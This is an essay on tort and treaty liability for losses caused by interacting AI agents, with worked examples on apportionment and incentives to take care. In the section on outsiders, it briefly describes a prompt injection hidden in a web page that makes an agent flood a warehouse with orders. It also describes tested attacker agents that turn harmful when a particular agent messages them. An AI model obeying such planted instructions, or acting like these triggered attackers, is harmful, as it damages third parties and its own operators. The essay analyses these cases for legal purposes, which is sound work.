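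Courts can order A, B and the warehouse to hand over the records they have, and the EU's new product liability rules also include disclosure powers, but no court can order a firm to produce a log it has already deleted. An American federal court can tell jurors to assume that missing electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to keep them from its opponent. A firm that routinely wipes its logs every week, before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit, would usually avoid that instruction. Du and Chen's Audita treats deletion more strictly. It widens the range of possible responsibility and reports whose message is missing, so a firm cannot get a clean result by deleting the evidence.

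Even when everyone keeps records, investigators sometimes cannot tell from them which agent caused the harm. *CARE* (2026) describes a method for diagnosing failures in customer-service agents, in which investigators do reruns and change the model, the instructions and the tools separately to see which caused the failure. If they still cannot isolate the cause, they label it "multi-cause or unknown". That is sound engineering, but a claimant with the burden of proof loses if the cause is unknown.

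### When the claimant cannot know who did it

American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to the defendants when a claimant cannot prove which of them caused the harm. The best-known case is *Summers v. Tice*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1948. Two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of a companion, and a pellet struck him in the eye. The pellet was equally likely to have come from either gun, so he could not show that either hunter was more likely than not to have hit him. The court held that both had been careless and that each had to prove he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so both were liable.

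C does not need the *Summers* rule when each agent sends 1,200 orders, because both agents then contributed to the jam. The rule would help if only one agent did the harm and nobody could tell which. Suppose A and B both carelessly gave their agents permission to cancel other firms' bookings, one of the agents cancelled C's, and the warehouse did not record which. *Summers* fits this case well, and may fit it better than it fit the facts in 1948, because A and B have logs and a strong reason to produce them if they would have to pay for staying silent.

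But the rule applies only when every defendant was careless, so C would have to prove that both A and B were negligent before the burden of proof shifted to them. If B had given its agent no such permission, B would not be liable, and A would be the obvious culprit. If both firms had set up their agents properly and one agent had exploited a flaw in the warehouse's software, C could not use *Summers* against either firm.

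The California Supreme Court went further in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A man had his appendix removed in hospital and woke with a painful shoulder injury that led to muscle wasting. He had been unconscious and could not identify who had hurt him. The court let him proceed against the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of his body or the equipment, and left it to them to explain what had happened. He won at the later trial, although the staff who testified said they had seen nothing that would explain the injury.

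The closest parallel to a patient under anaesthetic is a customer who hands a task to one agent, which passes parts of it to agents from four other companies. Like the patient, the customer has given up control and cannot see what happens. The companies hold the logs, and they chose to work together, at least through their software. C's position is weaker because it never entrusted anything to A or B, and those two firms had no relationship with each other.

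*Ybarra* also depends on the inference that such an injury does not normally happen without carelessness, since an appendix operation should not damage a shoulder. But interactions between two agents can cause harm even when everyone took reasonable care. A court that drew the inference from every unexplained failure would impose something close to strict liability. Many American courts have been unwilling to extend *Ybarra* much beyond the operating theatre, and they would probably hesitate here too.

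*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that pregnant women had taken to prevent miscarriage. Years later, some of their daughters developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Judith Sindell could not prove which one had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court thought there were too many possible makers to apply the rule from *Summers*. It held that if she sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made those pills.

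Market share was a fair measure of risk in *Sindell* because every company made DES to the same formula. Ordering agents differ in how often they jam a queue, and even the same agent can be safe or dangerous depending on its instructions, so a firm with 40 percent of the market might have created 5 percent of the danger. *Sindell* would fit better if many firms used identical copies of one agent, but C could then sue the developer instead. The doctrine would work about as badly for small, untraceable pieces of space debris, since States differ greatly in how much debris they leave.

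English courts are more cautious. Their best-known exception, from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* in 2002, lets a worker with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, sue any employer that carelessly exposed him to asbestos, even if he cannot prove which exposure caused the disease. Judges have kept that exception narrow and are unlikely to make a similar one for C, whose loss is purely financial.

### Outsiders who manipulate an agent

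Sometimes a third party sets off the harm. Suppose a vandal hides an instruction on a public web page for any agent that reads it to resend its orders every minute. A's agent visits the page to check a delivery rule, follows the instruction and jams the warehouse. A will argue that the vandal is an intervening cause and that A is a victim too.

In American law, a deliberate act by someone else does not automatically excuse a careless defendant. Under the influential *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the defendant is still liable if the risk of such an act is what made its conduct careless. If a hotel leaves a guest's lock broken and a burglar walks in, the hotel cannot simply blame the burglar. Hidden instructions are a well-known weakness of AI agents. If A let its agent obey text from any web page and set no limit on orders, both A and the vandal are liable, because A should have guarded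 against what the vandal did. If A had set sensible limits and the vandal had found a new way around them, A would have a good defence.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view is that developers and deployers will seldom be liable for criminal misuse. This is most persuasive when a criminal uses their own copy of an agent to commit fraud, and less so when an agent with access to its owner's accounts follows a stranger's instructions.

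Burgess would place much more of the responsibility on the agent that receives the instruction. He argues, under what he calls the Downstream Principle, that nobody can force an independent agent to accept a message, so the receiver is responsible for acting on it. He compares this to throwing a ball, where the catcher decides whether to catch it. On this view, A is responsible for its agent's decision to obey, however cleverly the hidden sentence was written.

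This principle usefully corrects the idea that a manipulated agent's owner is always innocent, but it goes too far. The warehouse also accepted the orders, and it was further downstream than A's agent, so applying the principle strictly would make the warehouse responsible for its own jam and do little to hold the vandal to account. Burgess accepts that blame will often be a compromise between several parties and may shift towards whoever ran an agent under negligent policies, which brings his position close to ordinary negligence law.

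A participant can manipulate another's agent without hacking anything. Du and Chen tested attackers that behaved well except when a particular innocent agent sent a message, which they answered with a harmful command. In the warehouse, B could instruct its agent to flood the queue whenever A's agent placed an order. There would have been no jam if A's agent had stayed silent, so A's agent is a but-for cause. In all 600 simulated attacks, the innocent agent received the maximum degree of responsibility, 1, but Audita never found it at fault, because it had broken no duty. A would have the same defence to a negligence claim. Under a strict rule that required only causation, as with the hijacked satellite, A might have to pay for a jam that B had arranged, unless the rule included a defence for deliberate acts by others.

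## Dividing the loss among several responsible parties

Suppose firm C has proved that the agents of firms A and B together jammed the warehouse, and that both firms were careless. A court still has to decide how much of the $900,000 C may collect from each firm and how much each should ultimately bear. The two amounts can differ because a firm that pays C more than its share can try to recover the excess from the other through a claim for contribution.

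### How the space treaty divides a loss

Article IV of the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* (1972) covers collisions between two space objects that harm a third State. The two launching States are jointly and severally liable, so the third State can collect its whole loss from either. As with other claims under the Convention, that State has to prove fault only if the harm happened in space.

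The launching States then divide the cost between themselves according to how much each was at fault, or equally if nobody can establish that. By this method, A and B would bear $600,000 and $300,000 if A was twice as much at fault as B, and $450,000 each if the shares were unknown. Either way, C could send the whole bill to A and leave A to pursue B. (The treaty does not cover purely economic loss like C's, so the example borrows only its method of division.)

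The two States' joint liability for harm in orbit rests on "the fault of either" of them, which is ambiguous. Read literally, this could make a blameless State pay for harm to a third State's satellite because the other State was careless, and then try to recover the money. On a narrower reading, each State pays only if it was itself at fault. No tribunal has had to choose between the readings. If a court applied the literal reading to the warehouse, a careful firm A would have to pay C for B's carelessness, and would bear the loss if B couldn't reimburse it.

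### Equal shares and shares by fault

Shipping law took centuries to reach a similar formula. By the nineteenth century, English and American courts split the damage equally whenever both ships were at fault, even if one was much more at fault than the other. The *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1910), a treaty on collisions between ships, replaced this with shares in proportion to fault. It kept equal shares for cases where the faults are equal or cannot be measured.

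Under the 1910 treaty, each owner bears its own damage if the cause of a collision remains in doubt. If both ships were at fault and only the proportions are unclear, the owners split the loss equally. Under a similar rule for AI agents, C would recover $450,000 from each firm if it could prove that both were at fault but not by how much. It would recover nothing if investigators could not work out what had jammed the warehouse.

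The United States never joined the treaty and kept equal division until 1975. One night in December 1968, the tanker Mary A. Whalen ran aground outside New York Harbor. The Coast Guard had failed to keep a breakwater light working, but the captain had set his course by guesswork even though he had radar, a chart and a searchlight. The trial judge put 25 percent of the fault on the Coast Guard and 75 percent on the ship, but equal division still made the government pay for half the damage. In *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc.* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned that rule, so the government would owe only a quarter. American shipping law still uses equal division as a fallback, on the same terms as the treaty.

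Defenders of equal division had argued that it made cases easier to settle, since nobody had to negotiate over percentages. The judges replied that a party only slightly to blame has good reason to keep litigating if settling would mean paying half the loss. They also noted that the presumption from *The Pennsylvania* made equal division even harsher.

Dividing the loss by fault is fairer, but the shares are rough estimates. In the Ever Smart case, judges first assigned 80 percent of the liability to one ship and later reduced its share to 70 percent. A change of that size would move $90,000 of C's loss from one firm to the other.

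The same percentages can also determine what A and B owe each other for their own losses. Suppose the jam cost A $120,000 and B $30,000, and A was twice as much at fault. B owes A a third of $120,000, or $40,000, and A owes B two thirds of $30,000, or $20,000. B therefore pays A a net $20,000. Under equal division, B would pay $45,000, even though A was mostly to blame.

### When one party cannot pay

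If both firms can pay, C recovers the full loss however the court divides it. If B is bankrupt or nobody can find it, C's recovery depends on whether liability is joint or separate. Under separate liability, which American lawyers call several or proportionate liability, each party owes the victim only its own share.

| If B pays nothing | A pays under joint and several liability | A pays under separate liability |
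|---|---|---|
| A was twice as much at fault as B | $900,000 | $600,000 |
| Nobody can establish the shares | $900,000 | $450,000 |

C recovers only what A pays, so under separate liability C bears B's share itself. If B has vanished, its logs probably have too, and a court may then be unable to measure the shares. A would benefit from this under separate liability. If A was really two thirds to blame, it would pay $150,000 less because B's records were missing.

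The space treaty imposes joint liability for all the damage it covers, while the 1910 treaty does so only for death and injury. For damage to cargo and other property on board, each ship is liable only for its share, even to an owner who had no part in the collision. One possible reason is that cargo owners usually have insurance, while an injured passenger may have no other source of compensation. American cargo owners opposed this part of the treaty, and the U.S. Supreme Court has cited their opposition as one reason the Senate never approved it. C has lost money and nobody was hurt, so by analogy with the 1910 treaty it would have only separate claims.

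There are also compromises. In *Coats v. Penrod Drilling Corp* (1995), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of Earl Coats, who badly injured his knee while testing equipment on a drilling rig. A jury put his loss at $925,000 and found him 20 percent at fault, the rig's owner Penrod 20 percent, and his employer 60 percent. After his own share was deducted, Coats could collect the remaining $740,000 from Penrod alone.

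Penrod objected that it was no more to blame than Coats, and proposed a rule that compares each defendant's fault only with the claimant's. Since Penrod and Coats were equally at fault, Penrod would have owed at most half of the loss, or $462,500. If the employer could not pay, Coats would have gone without the remaining $277,500 of the award. The court rejected this rule, partly because claimants would have to pursue every defendant to recover in full. It also noted that shipping law had for about a century combined joint liability with reduced awards for careless claimants.

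One advantage of Penrod's proposal for disputes between AI agents is that it treats bystanders and participants differently without needing a separate rule for each. C was not at fault, so comparing A's fault with C's would still leave A liable for the full $900,000. But suppose three firms were equally to blame for a jam, one of them lost $300,000, and another went bankrupt. Under ordinary joint liability, the injured firm could collect $200,000 from the remaining firm. Under Penrod's proposal it could collect $150,000, so the two solvent firms would share the risk of the third firm's bankruptcy.

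*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people assign fault for harm involving AI, describes other compromises that American states have tried. In some states, only a defendant with more than half of the fault may have to pay the whole loss. A would meet that condition if it were two thirds at fault, but not if it were half at fault. Such a threshold would work badly for large groups of agents. If ten firms were each 10 percent at fault, none would meet it, and C would have to collect $90,000 from each.

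### Chains of agents chosen at run time

The warehouse example has two firms with one agent each. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing transactions between agents, describes a longer chain. A logistics agent has authority to book freight up to a certain fee. It passes the job to a broker agent, which passes it to a carrier agent. The carrier agent then reserves a port slot at a fee above the limit. The booking is effectively irreversible, and the law has not settled which of the three should bear the cost.

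Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose among three rules for such cases: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

Suppose A now orders through a coordinating agent built by firm D. On the morning of the jam, that agent hires a purchasing agent from firm E, which A has never heard of. Under the presumption, C can sue D without first tracing the whole chain, and D could have designed its product to record every agent it called. D might rebut the presumption by showing that E's agent had ignored a clear limit on orders.

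Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, object that making only the coordinating agent's side liable gives nobody a reason to improve the agents it uses. Allowing D to recover from E would meet much of this objection. A larger problem is that the presumption works only within one chain, and B's agent belongs to another chain. If B also used a coordinating agent, C would have two presumed defendants, and the court would still need a rule for dividing the loss between their chains.

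Gabison and Xian say that courts dislike dividing the loss by each agent's causal contribution because contributions are hard to estimate. When courts cannot separate the causes, they write, courts turn to joint and several liability. The degree of responsibility that computer scientists use in causal analysis does not solve the problem, because the agents' degrees need not add up to 1.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) offers a formula intended to divide responsibility into shares that add up to 1. It gives each handoff a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the decision the first agent passes on. An agent's weight is the portion of the decision that reached it, minus whatever it passed on. If the logistics agent passes on 0.8 of the decision, its weight is 0.2. If the broker agent then passes on half of what it receives, its weight is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.4, and the carrier's is 0.8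 × 0.5, also 0.4.

These weights add up to 0.8, despite the paper's claimed proof that they always add up to 1. The formula leaves out the logistics agent, which kept the other 0.2 of the decision. Including that agent brings the total to 1. On an overcharge of $50,000, the logistics firm would then bear $10,000 and the other two firms $20,000 each.

The repaired formula still measures control over the decision and ignores fault. Even if the carrier's agent broke a clear spending limit, its firm would bear only 40 percent of the overcharge. An agent that passes on the whole decision has a weight of zero, so a firm could avoid liability by handing the decision to a careless stranger. *RAILS* handles this better by grading each delegation as an action in itself, including whom the agent chose and on what terms.

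Fault is a better basis for dividing the loss, provided there is evidence of it. Mukherjee and Chang would judge the developer by the agent's features at deployment, and the user by how they then used it. If logs are missing or selective, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging. This would help divide the loss between A and its developer, whose logs cover the same agent. But it would be unfair to hold A responsible for gaps in B's logs, which A could not have prevented.

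Suppose a court puts 20 percent of the fault on A, 30 percent on D, 20 percent on E and 30 percent on B. If E and B are bankrupt, their half of the $900,000 can't be collected from them. Under joint liability, C could still collect the full amount from D, but A and D would have to divide the shortfall. Nguyen and colleagues report that modern American law usually divides it in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. A would then bear $360,000 in total and D $540,000.

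Another approach is to treat the group of agents as one defendant. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to corporate law, under which a firm can be liable as a single entity for what its employees do together. This could work for a team of agents that one company has assembled. But agents that meet by chance at a warehouse have no common owner or shared funds, so C would still have to collect from the firms behind them.

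### Dividing the loss by contract

Firms that know they will work together can agree on their shares beforehand. Article V of the Liability Convention lets States that jointly launch an object divide the cost by agreement, but the agreement cannot reduce what an injured State may claim from any one of them. The same rule would be sensible for AI agents. A and its developer could agree that the developer will bear 70 percent of any loss their agent causes, and a court could enforce that split between them, but C could still collect from either.

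English law has not settled how such contracts interact with negligence when several agents are involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left the question open.

A victim's own contract can reduce what the victim recovers. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDermott, Inc. v. AmClyde* (1994), a crane's hook broke while McDermott was moving an offshore oil and gas platform, causing a loss of $2.1 million. The jury assigned 32 percent of the responsibility to AmClyde, which had made the crane, and 38 percent to River Don, which had supplied the hook. It assigned the other 30 percent jointly to McDermott and the sling suppliers, who had already settled for $1 million. McDermott's purchase contract prevented it from recovering anything from AmClyde.

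The judges held that River Don was liable for the percentage of the loss that the jury had assigned to it, or $798,000. McDermott could not pass AmClyde's share on to River Don, and River Don could not use the $1 million settlement to reduce its own share. On the same reasoning, if C settled with B for $100,000 when B's share was $300,000, A would still owe only $600,000, and C would end up with $700,000 because it had accepted too little from B. If B instead had no money, joint liability would make A cover B's share. Steamship Mutual, an insurer of shipowners, draws this distinction between a poor settlement and a shortfall the claimant did not cause.

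Contracts are harder to arrange when an agent chooses its partners seconds before a job starts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes fixing the terms in advance through "liability firebreaks". At certain points in a chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down (in practice, the party behind the agent would accept it) or stop and ask its user for new authority. In the freight example, the broker's firm would guarantee the carrier's booking, or the logistics firm would be asked to approve the higher fee. This would protect the user who started the chain, but it would protect C only if the guarantee also covered outsiders.

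Some laws limit how companies can divide liability by contract. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the state's earlier AI law, divides fault between developers and deployers when an automated system contributes to unlawful discrimination. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that each party is liable according to its relative fault and cannot use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. The Act creates no new joint and several liability. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, if the state's attorney general finishes the required rules by then, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. Its method could be a model for other kinds of claims, but it covers only developers and deployers of the system that influenced the decision, so it would not divide a loss between A and B.

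### Paying for a stranger's agent

Joint and several liability can make the richest party pay for harm caused by other people's agents. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which a defendant and the victim are each 1 percent at fault. The defendant may have to pay $99,000. If the other companies in a long chain are small, a large developer with a minor share of the fault would be the obvious one to sue.

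The traditional reply is that a careless party should be liable for all the harm its carelessness caused, even if someone else's carelessness was also necessary. This is persuasive for a jam that A could have prevented alone, but it does not justify making A pay for losses it did not contribute to, such as those from before its mistake. If B cannot pay, someone else has to bear B's share, and C is the only one of the three that did nothing wrong.

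Defendants can also protect themselves to some extent. D could refuse to let its coordinating agent hire agents from uninsured firms, or demand a guarantee from each firm. A has no such option with B, because it never chose to deal with B. A therefore has a much stronger complaint than D about paying for strangers, although C's need for compensation is the same in both cases.

A related worry is that juries will invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the legal rule affects findings of fault by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in hypothetical cases involving generative AI. Some participants learned about joint and several liability and could see how the percentages of fault they assigned would change the payments. They were an estimated 0.6 percentage points more likely than the others to find the deployer at least 1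 percent at fault, with a margin of roughly seven points either way. But participants did not know how much money anyone had, so the experiment is weak evidence about how jurors would treat a rich defendant beside a bankrupt one.

The same experiment also gives a reason for joint liability. At first, participants could assign fault to the AI system, and 36 percent did so in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault. In 73 percent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least some of that blame moved to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. The figure fell to 27 percent after the researchers allowed for participants who had scaled up everyone's share. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users, since users usually have less money. Joint liability would not help victims whose own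 share of the blame had grown.

Insurance could settle much of the argument over joint and separate liability, because C receives the same amount under either rule when everyone can pay. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a system in which every agent carries liability insurance, and the insurer pays the victim first, then recovers the money from whoever was liable. If B had at least $300,000 of cover and was one third at fault, A would not have to pay B's share. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before their agents are certified.

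Whether C could recover its loss would depend on the details of such policies. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes checking claims automatically against a record of the agent's actions. But the agent's user makes the claim and has to show that the agent broke its provider's policy. C was not a user of either agent, and both agents may have followed their providers' policies throughout the jam. The system also does not cover attacks that compromise the record, including those that hand work to agents without the recording software. C would need insurance that pays outsiders for harm caused by agents working as intended, and even then somebody would have to identify B before B's insurer could pay.

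## How fault and strict liability change the incentive to take care

The rules that divide a loss after an accident also affect how careful firms are beforehand. If firm A expects to pay for any harm its ordering agent does to others, it has a reason to limit the agent's orders. If it expects to escape payment, it may not bother. Economists have modelled this effect since the early 1970s. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) surveys the results, many of which are his own.

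### When both sides can take care

Suppose the agents of firms A and B may interfere with each other in a way that costs B $100 and A nothing. Each firm can spend $4 on taking care, for example by testing its agent and capping its orders. The expected loss is the chance of an accident multiplied by $100.

| Who takes care | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
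| Neither firm | 20% | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| One firm | 12% | $12 | $4 | $16 |
| Both firms | 5% | $5 | $8 | $13 |

Both firms should take care, because that gives the lowest total of spending on care and expected loss. Without liability, only B would take care. It would spend $4 to cut its own expected loss from $20 to $12, but A would spend nothing to protect B, so the total would be $16.

Negligence law solves this if B can always prove A's carelessness. A careless A would expect to pay $12, so it spends $4 on care instead. B then knows it will bear any loss itself. Care costs B $9 in all ($4 plus an expected loss of $5), and carelessness costs it $12, so B takes care too. If everything works, the threat of damages leads A to take care, and A never has to pay them.

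Now suppose B can prove A's carelessness only 30 percent of the time, perhaps because A holds the logs. Carelessness then costs A an expected $3.60, less than the $4 cost of care, so A stops taking care. B still takes care, and the total is $16, the same as if A owed B nothing.

The fault rule narrowly fails to make A take care here. It would succeed if B could prove its case slightly more than a third of the time, so a fault rule can work even when many lawsuits fail. But this assumes that a careless A pays for every accident. Of the 12 accidents in 100 that happen when only A is careless, 5 would have happened even if A had taken care. If a court applied the but-for test and made A pay only for the other 7, B would have to prove its case more than 57 percent of the time to keep A careful.

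Courts could also raise the damages. If A pays only 30 percent of the time, an award of $333 brings its expected payment back to $12. Shavell supports larger awards when injurers often escape liability, though a court would have to estimate how often that happens. He also warns that firms may take more care than is worthwhile when courts sometimes mistake careful firms for careless ones. Larger awards can make this worse.

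Under strict liability, B no longer has to prove that A was careless, but if A always pays, B has no reason to take care. The usual solution is a defence of victim negligence, under which A pays unless it can prove that B was careless. With perfect proof, both firms take care and the total is $13. But if A can prove B's carelessness only 30 percent of the time, carelessness costs B $3.60, so B stops taking care and the total is $16 again.

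Strict liability with this defence therefore shifts the weak incentive to take care from A to B. It does better than negligence only if B's carelessness is easier to prove than A's. For instance, if A could prove B's carelessness half the time, carelessness would cost B $6, and both firms would take care.

### When the victim can do nothing

The comparison changes if the loss falls on C, a bystander who cannot affect the risk. Suppose the chance of a $100 loss is 12 percent if A is careless and 5 percent if A takes care, which again costs $4. The expected total cost is $12 without care and $9 with it.

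Under negligence with a 30 percent chance of proving fault, A again prefers an expected payment of $3.60 to spending $4 on care, so it is careless. Under strict liability, A pays for the loss either way. It takes care because that costs it $9 instead of $12, and nobody has to prove fault. There is also no victim who might take less care as a result.

This gives an economic reason for a split like the space treaty's, in addition to the drafters' own reasons. Strict liability to bystanders removes a difficult question of proof, while between participants it only changes whose carelessness someone has to prove.

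C must still link the loss to A's agent. If C can do that only half the time, carelessness costs A an expected $6 and taking care costs it $6.50, so A doesn't take care. A will take care only if C can trace the loss more than 57 percent of the time. Yao thinks strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of the interaction is unavailable, but that holds only if the missing evidence concerns fault, not which agents were involved.

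### When two firms harm the same bystander

Shavell shows that strict liability can work badly when two firms contribute to the same loss, as in the warehouse jam, because each bears too little of it. Suppose the chances are those in the table, but the $100 loss falls on C, and A and B always split it equally. If B takes care, A can expect to pay $6.50 if it also takes care ($4 plus half of the $5 expected loss) and $6 if it doesn't. A is therefore careless if B takes care, and the same reasoning applies to B. At least one of them will be careless, so the total expected cost, including care, is at least $16.

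He concludes that a negligence rule is better for two independent injurers, because if only one firm is careless, it has to pay for the whole loss. This again depends on proof. If the chance of proof were 30 percent, a careless A would expect to pay $3.60, and the rule would fail as before.

Combining the two rules works much better. Suppose A and B are strictly liable to C, but divide the cost between themselves by fault, and equally if nobody can prove fault. The treaty divides the cost this way when two States' objects collide and cause damage on the ground. If A is careless and B is not, A bears the whole loss the 30 percent of the time its fault can be proved and half the loss otherwise, or 65 percent on average. Carelessness costs A $7.80 and care still costs $6.50, so both firms take care and the total is $13. A has this incentive as long as its carelessness can be proved a little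 more than 8 percent of the time.

A starts out bearing half the loss under this combination, so even weak evidence of fault is enough to give it a reason to take care. The calculation assumes that C can trace the loss to both firms, that both can pay, and that courts never mistake a careful firm for a careless one.

### How often firms use their agents

Firms also choose how much to use their agents. In the earlier case where only A can affect C's risk, each use of A's agent costs society $9 even when A is careful, with $4 going to care and $5 to C's expected losses. Under negligence, a careful A pays only the $4, so it will run the agent for a job worth $6 to it, even though the job costs society $3 more than it is worth. Under strict liability, A pays the full $9 and does not run the agent for that job.

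Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) uses this distinction between care and activity to compare the two rules. When both injurer and victim choose how active to be, neither rule leads both to choose the right level. Negligence leads injurers to be too active, and strict liability leads victims to be too active because they know they will be compensated. Which rule is better depends on whose activity matters more.

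Courts usually ask whether a firm took care in what it did, and seldom whether it should have done less of it. This probably matters more for AI agents than for most machines, because a firm can run another thousand copies very cheaply. A thousand careful uses would impose $5,000 in expected losses on C, and A would owe none of it under negligence. Capping an ordering agent is a partial exception, since the cap is both a precaution and a limit on activity.

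American courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) calls the second condition a serious mistake, because it excludes every dangerous activity that is common. If ordering agents became common, this condition would rule out strict liability for them just as the total harm they cause was growing.

### Firms that cannot pay

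A firm with few assets has less to lose from liability. Suppose A has only $40 and might cause C's $100 loss. Under strict liability, carelessness has an expected cost to A of $4.80 (12 percent of $40), while care costs it $6 ($4 plus 5 percent of $40), so A is careless. Under negligence with perfect proof, a careful firm owes nothing, so care costs only $4 and A takes care. A needs more than about $57 in assets before it will take care under strict liability, but only about $33 under negligence. Negligence loses this advantage if fault is hard to prove.

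The law can respond by requiring insurance. If A must buy $100 of cover and the insurer can see whether A takes care, a fair premium is $12 for a careless firm and $5 for a careful one. Taking care costs $4 and saves A $7 in premium, so it is worthwhile. If the insurer cannot tell whether A takes care, it charges the same premium either way, and A has no reason to take care. Shavell notes that compulsory insurance can then make matters worse. For AI agents, the effect would depend largely on whether insurers could inspect their limits and logs.

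*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes many deployers who each decide how much to spend on checking what their agents do. When almost none of the harm falls on them, they stop checking altogether. Strict liability, compulsory insurance and required audit trails give deployers a reason to check by making them bear more of the risk.

Stricter rules can also change which firms enter the market. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that a higher standard of care for specialised agents might lead companies such as OpenAI and Google to avoid building them. Smaller firms might then build less reliable agents and have less money to compensate anyone they harmed.

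### Shavell's proposal for autonomous vehicles

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Shavell considers collisions in which both sides lose something. Travellers A and B ride in autonomous vehicles, and a collision costs each of them $25,000. If they are strictly liable to each other, each pays the other $25,000. The payments cancel out, so each still bears $25,000, as they would with no liability, although the collision cost $50,000 in total.

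This weakens their reasons to buy safer vehicles. Suppose a $1,000 feature would prevent 0.025 accidents on average, saving the two of them $1,250 together. A should buy it, but A bears only half the loss and would save only $625, so A doesn't. For the same reason, A would also travel too much.

Making manufacturers strictly liable does not help in Shavell's model. They recover the cost by charging travellers a fee for each mile, and travellers receive compensation for their own losses, so each traveller again bears only $25,000 per accident.

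Shavell would instead make each side pay the State for the harm to the other. If A and B each lose $25,000, each bears its own loss and pays the State $25,000 for the other's. Because they are strangers who make their choices separately, each then takes the full $50,000 cost of the accident into account, even though they bear $100,000 between them. In the earlier example, where only B loses $100, A would pay the State $100 and B would bear its own loss. Carelessness would cost each firm $12 and care $9, so both would take care without anyone having to prove fault.

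A fault rule for manufacturers could make vehicles safe enough in this model, but it would not stop people travelling too much. Shavell also doubts that courts could set good standards for so many technical choices, such as whether sensors should detect black ice. Under strict liability, manufacturers have a reason to make any improvement worth its cost, even if a court would not think to require it.

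A and B have an obvious incentive to hide the collision, because doing so saves them $50,000 between them. Shavell thinks this problem is manageable for autonomous vehicles, because electronic systems will record their movements and the State can require reports. He is much less sure about other accidents. He also expects people to insure against their own losses, since they would get no compensation from each other.

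In the warehouse jam, ordinary strict liability would make A and B swap their losses of $120,000 and $30,000. They might also pay lawyers a good deal, since Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Under Shavell's proposal, each firm would bear the full $150,000, but the firms could hide the jam more easily than two drivers could hide a crash, because the law does not require them to keep full logs.

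### Making manufacturers pay when nobody was careless

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) object in *Liability for robots II* that victims have little reason to sue if the State gets the money. They instead propose "manufacturer residual liability", under which a careless operator pays for the harm a robot does and a careless victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays the victim, even if the robot had no defect.

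The main purpose of making manufacturers pay for the remaining accidents is to encourage research into safer robots, because courts can rarely judge how much a manufacturer should have spent on it. In the model, doubling research spending halves the expected loss. If the expected loss is $100 divided by the number of dollars spent, the best amount to spend is $10, which leaves an expected loss of $10. Spending $5 would save $5 on research but add $10 to the expected loss. A manufacturer that pays for the remaining accidents therefore has a reason to find the best amount. Competition should also make safer robots cheaper, because their prices include less liability.

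The manufacturer could also charge for each use of a robot, which would discourage operators from using it too much. The manufacturer would have a reason to build in a log, since it could avoid paying by proving that the operator was careless. In the first example, better logs would only have to raise the chance of proving A's carelessness from 30 percent to just over 33 percent to make A careful again.

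Guerra and colleagues assume that a human operator has some control over the robot. If nobody does, their rule becomes strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was careless. If the victim's side is also fully automated, that defence disappears. A collision between two such agents would then fall under strict liability alone, which makes no difference in Shavell's model.

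That result depends on buyers knowing how safe each vehicle is. If they know, they demand safer vehicles to protect themselves, even without liability. A firm buying an ordering agent often won't know how it behaves around other agents, so the developer could sell an unsafe one without losing customers. Developer liability might therefore do more good with AI agents than with Shavell's cars.

The rule also treats the manufacturer as a single company. If the developers of A's and B's agents each pay a share of C's loss, each may again bear too little of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the person who approves an agent's last step may be liable, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not, and so has little reason to fix it.

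### Models of AI developers and users

Newer models differ on who should pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh) compares making developers liable with making operators liable when AI systems produce false output. In this model, operator liability can be worthwhile only if it leads operators to monitor the systems, and the best rule may change as the technology develops. *Tort Law for Robots* (Guerra and Pi, 2024) also finds that the efficient rule depends on the stage of development. On this view, A should be liable if it can watch and stop its agent. If the agent acts too fast for that, making A pay would do little to prevent the jam.

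*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies one company that supplies a model to many businesses. Making the supplier liable gives it a reason to make those businesses invest in safety, but it also lowers everyone's profits and leaves less money for safety, so total safety investment can rise or fall. The supplier may also pass its liability on through higher access fees, much as Shavell's manufacturers do through mileage fees.

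Eric Talley's *Automatorts*, which models encounters between algorithms and human decision makers, comes closest to the case of two agents affecting each other. It finds that several familiar negligence rules can give both sides the right incentives, but also concludes that the law would have to rethink its standards of fault, including those for humans. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) examines a related danger, that human drivers may become less careful when autonomous vehicles share the road. Similarly, a firm might test its own agent less if it expected other agents to give way.

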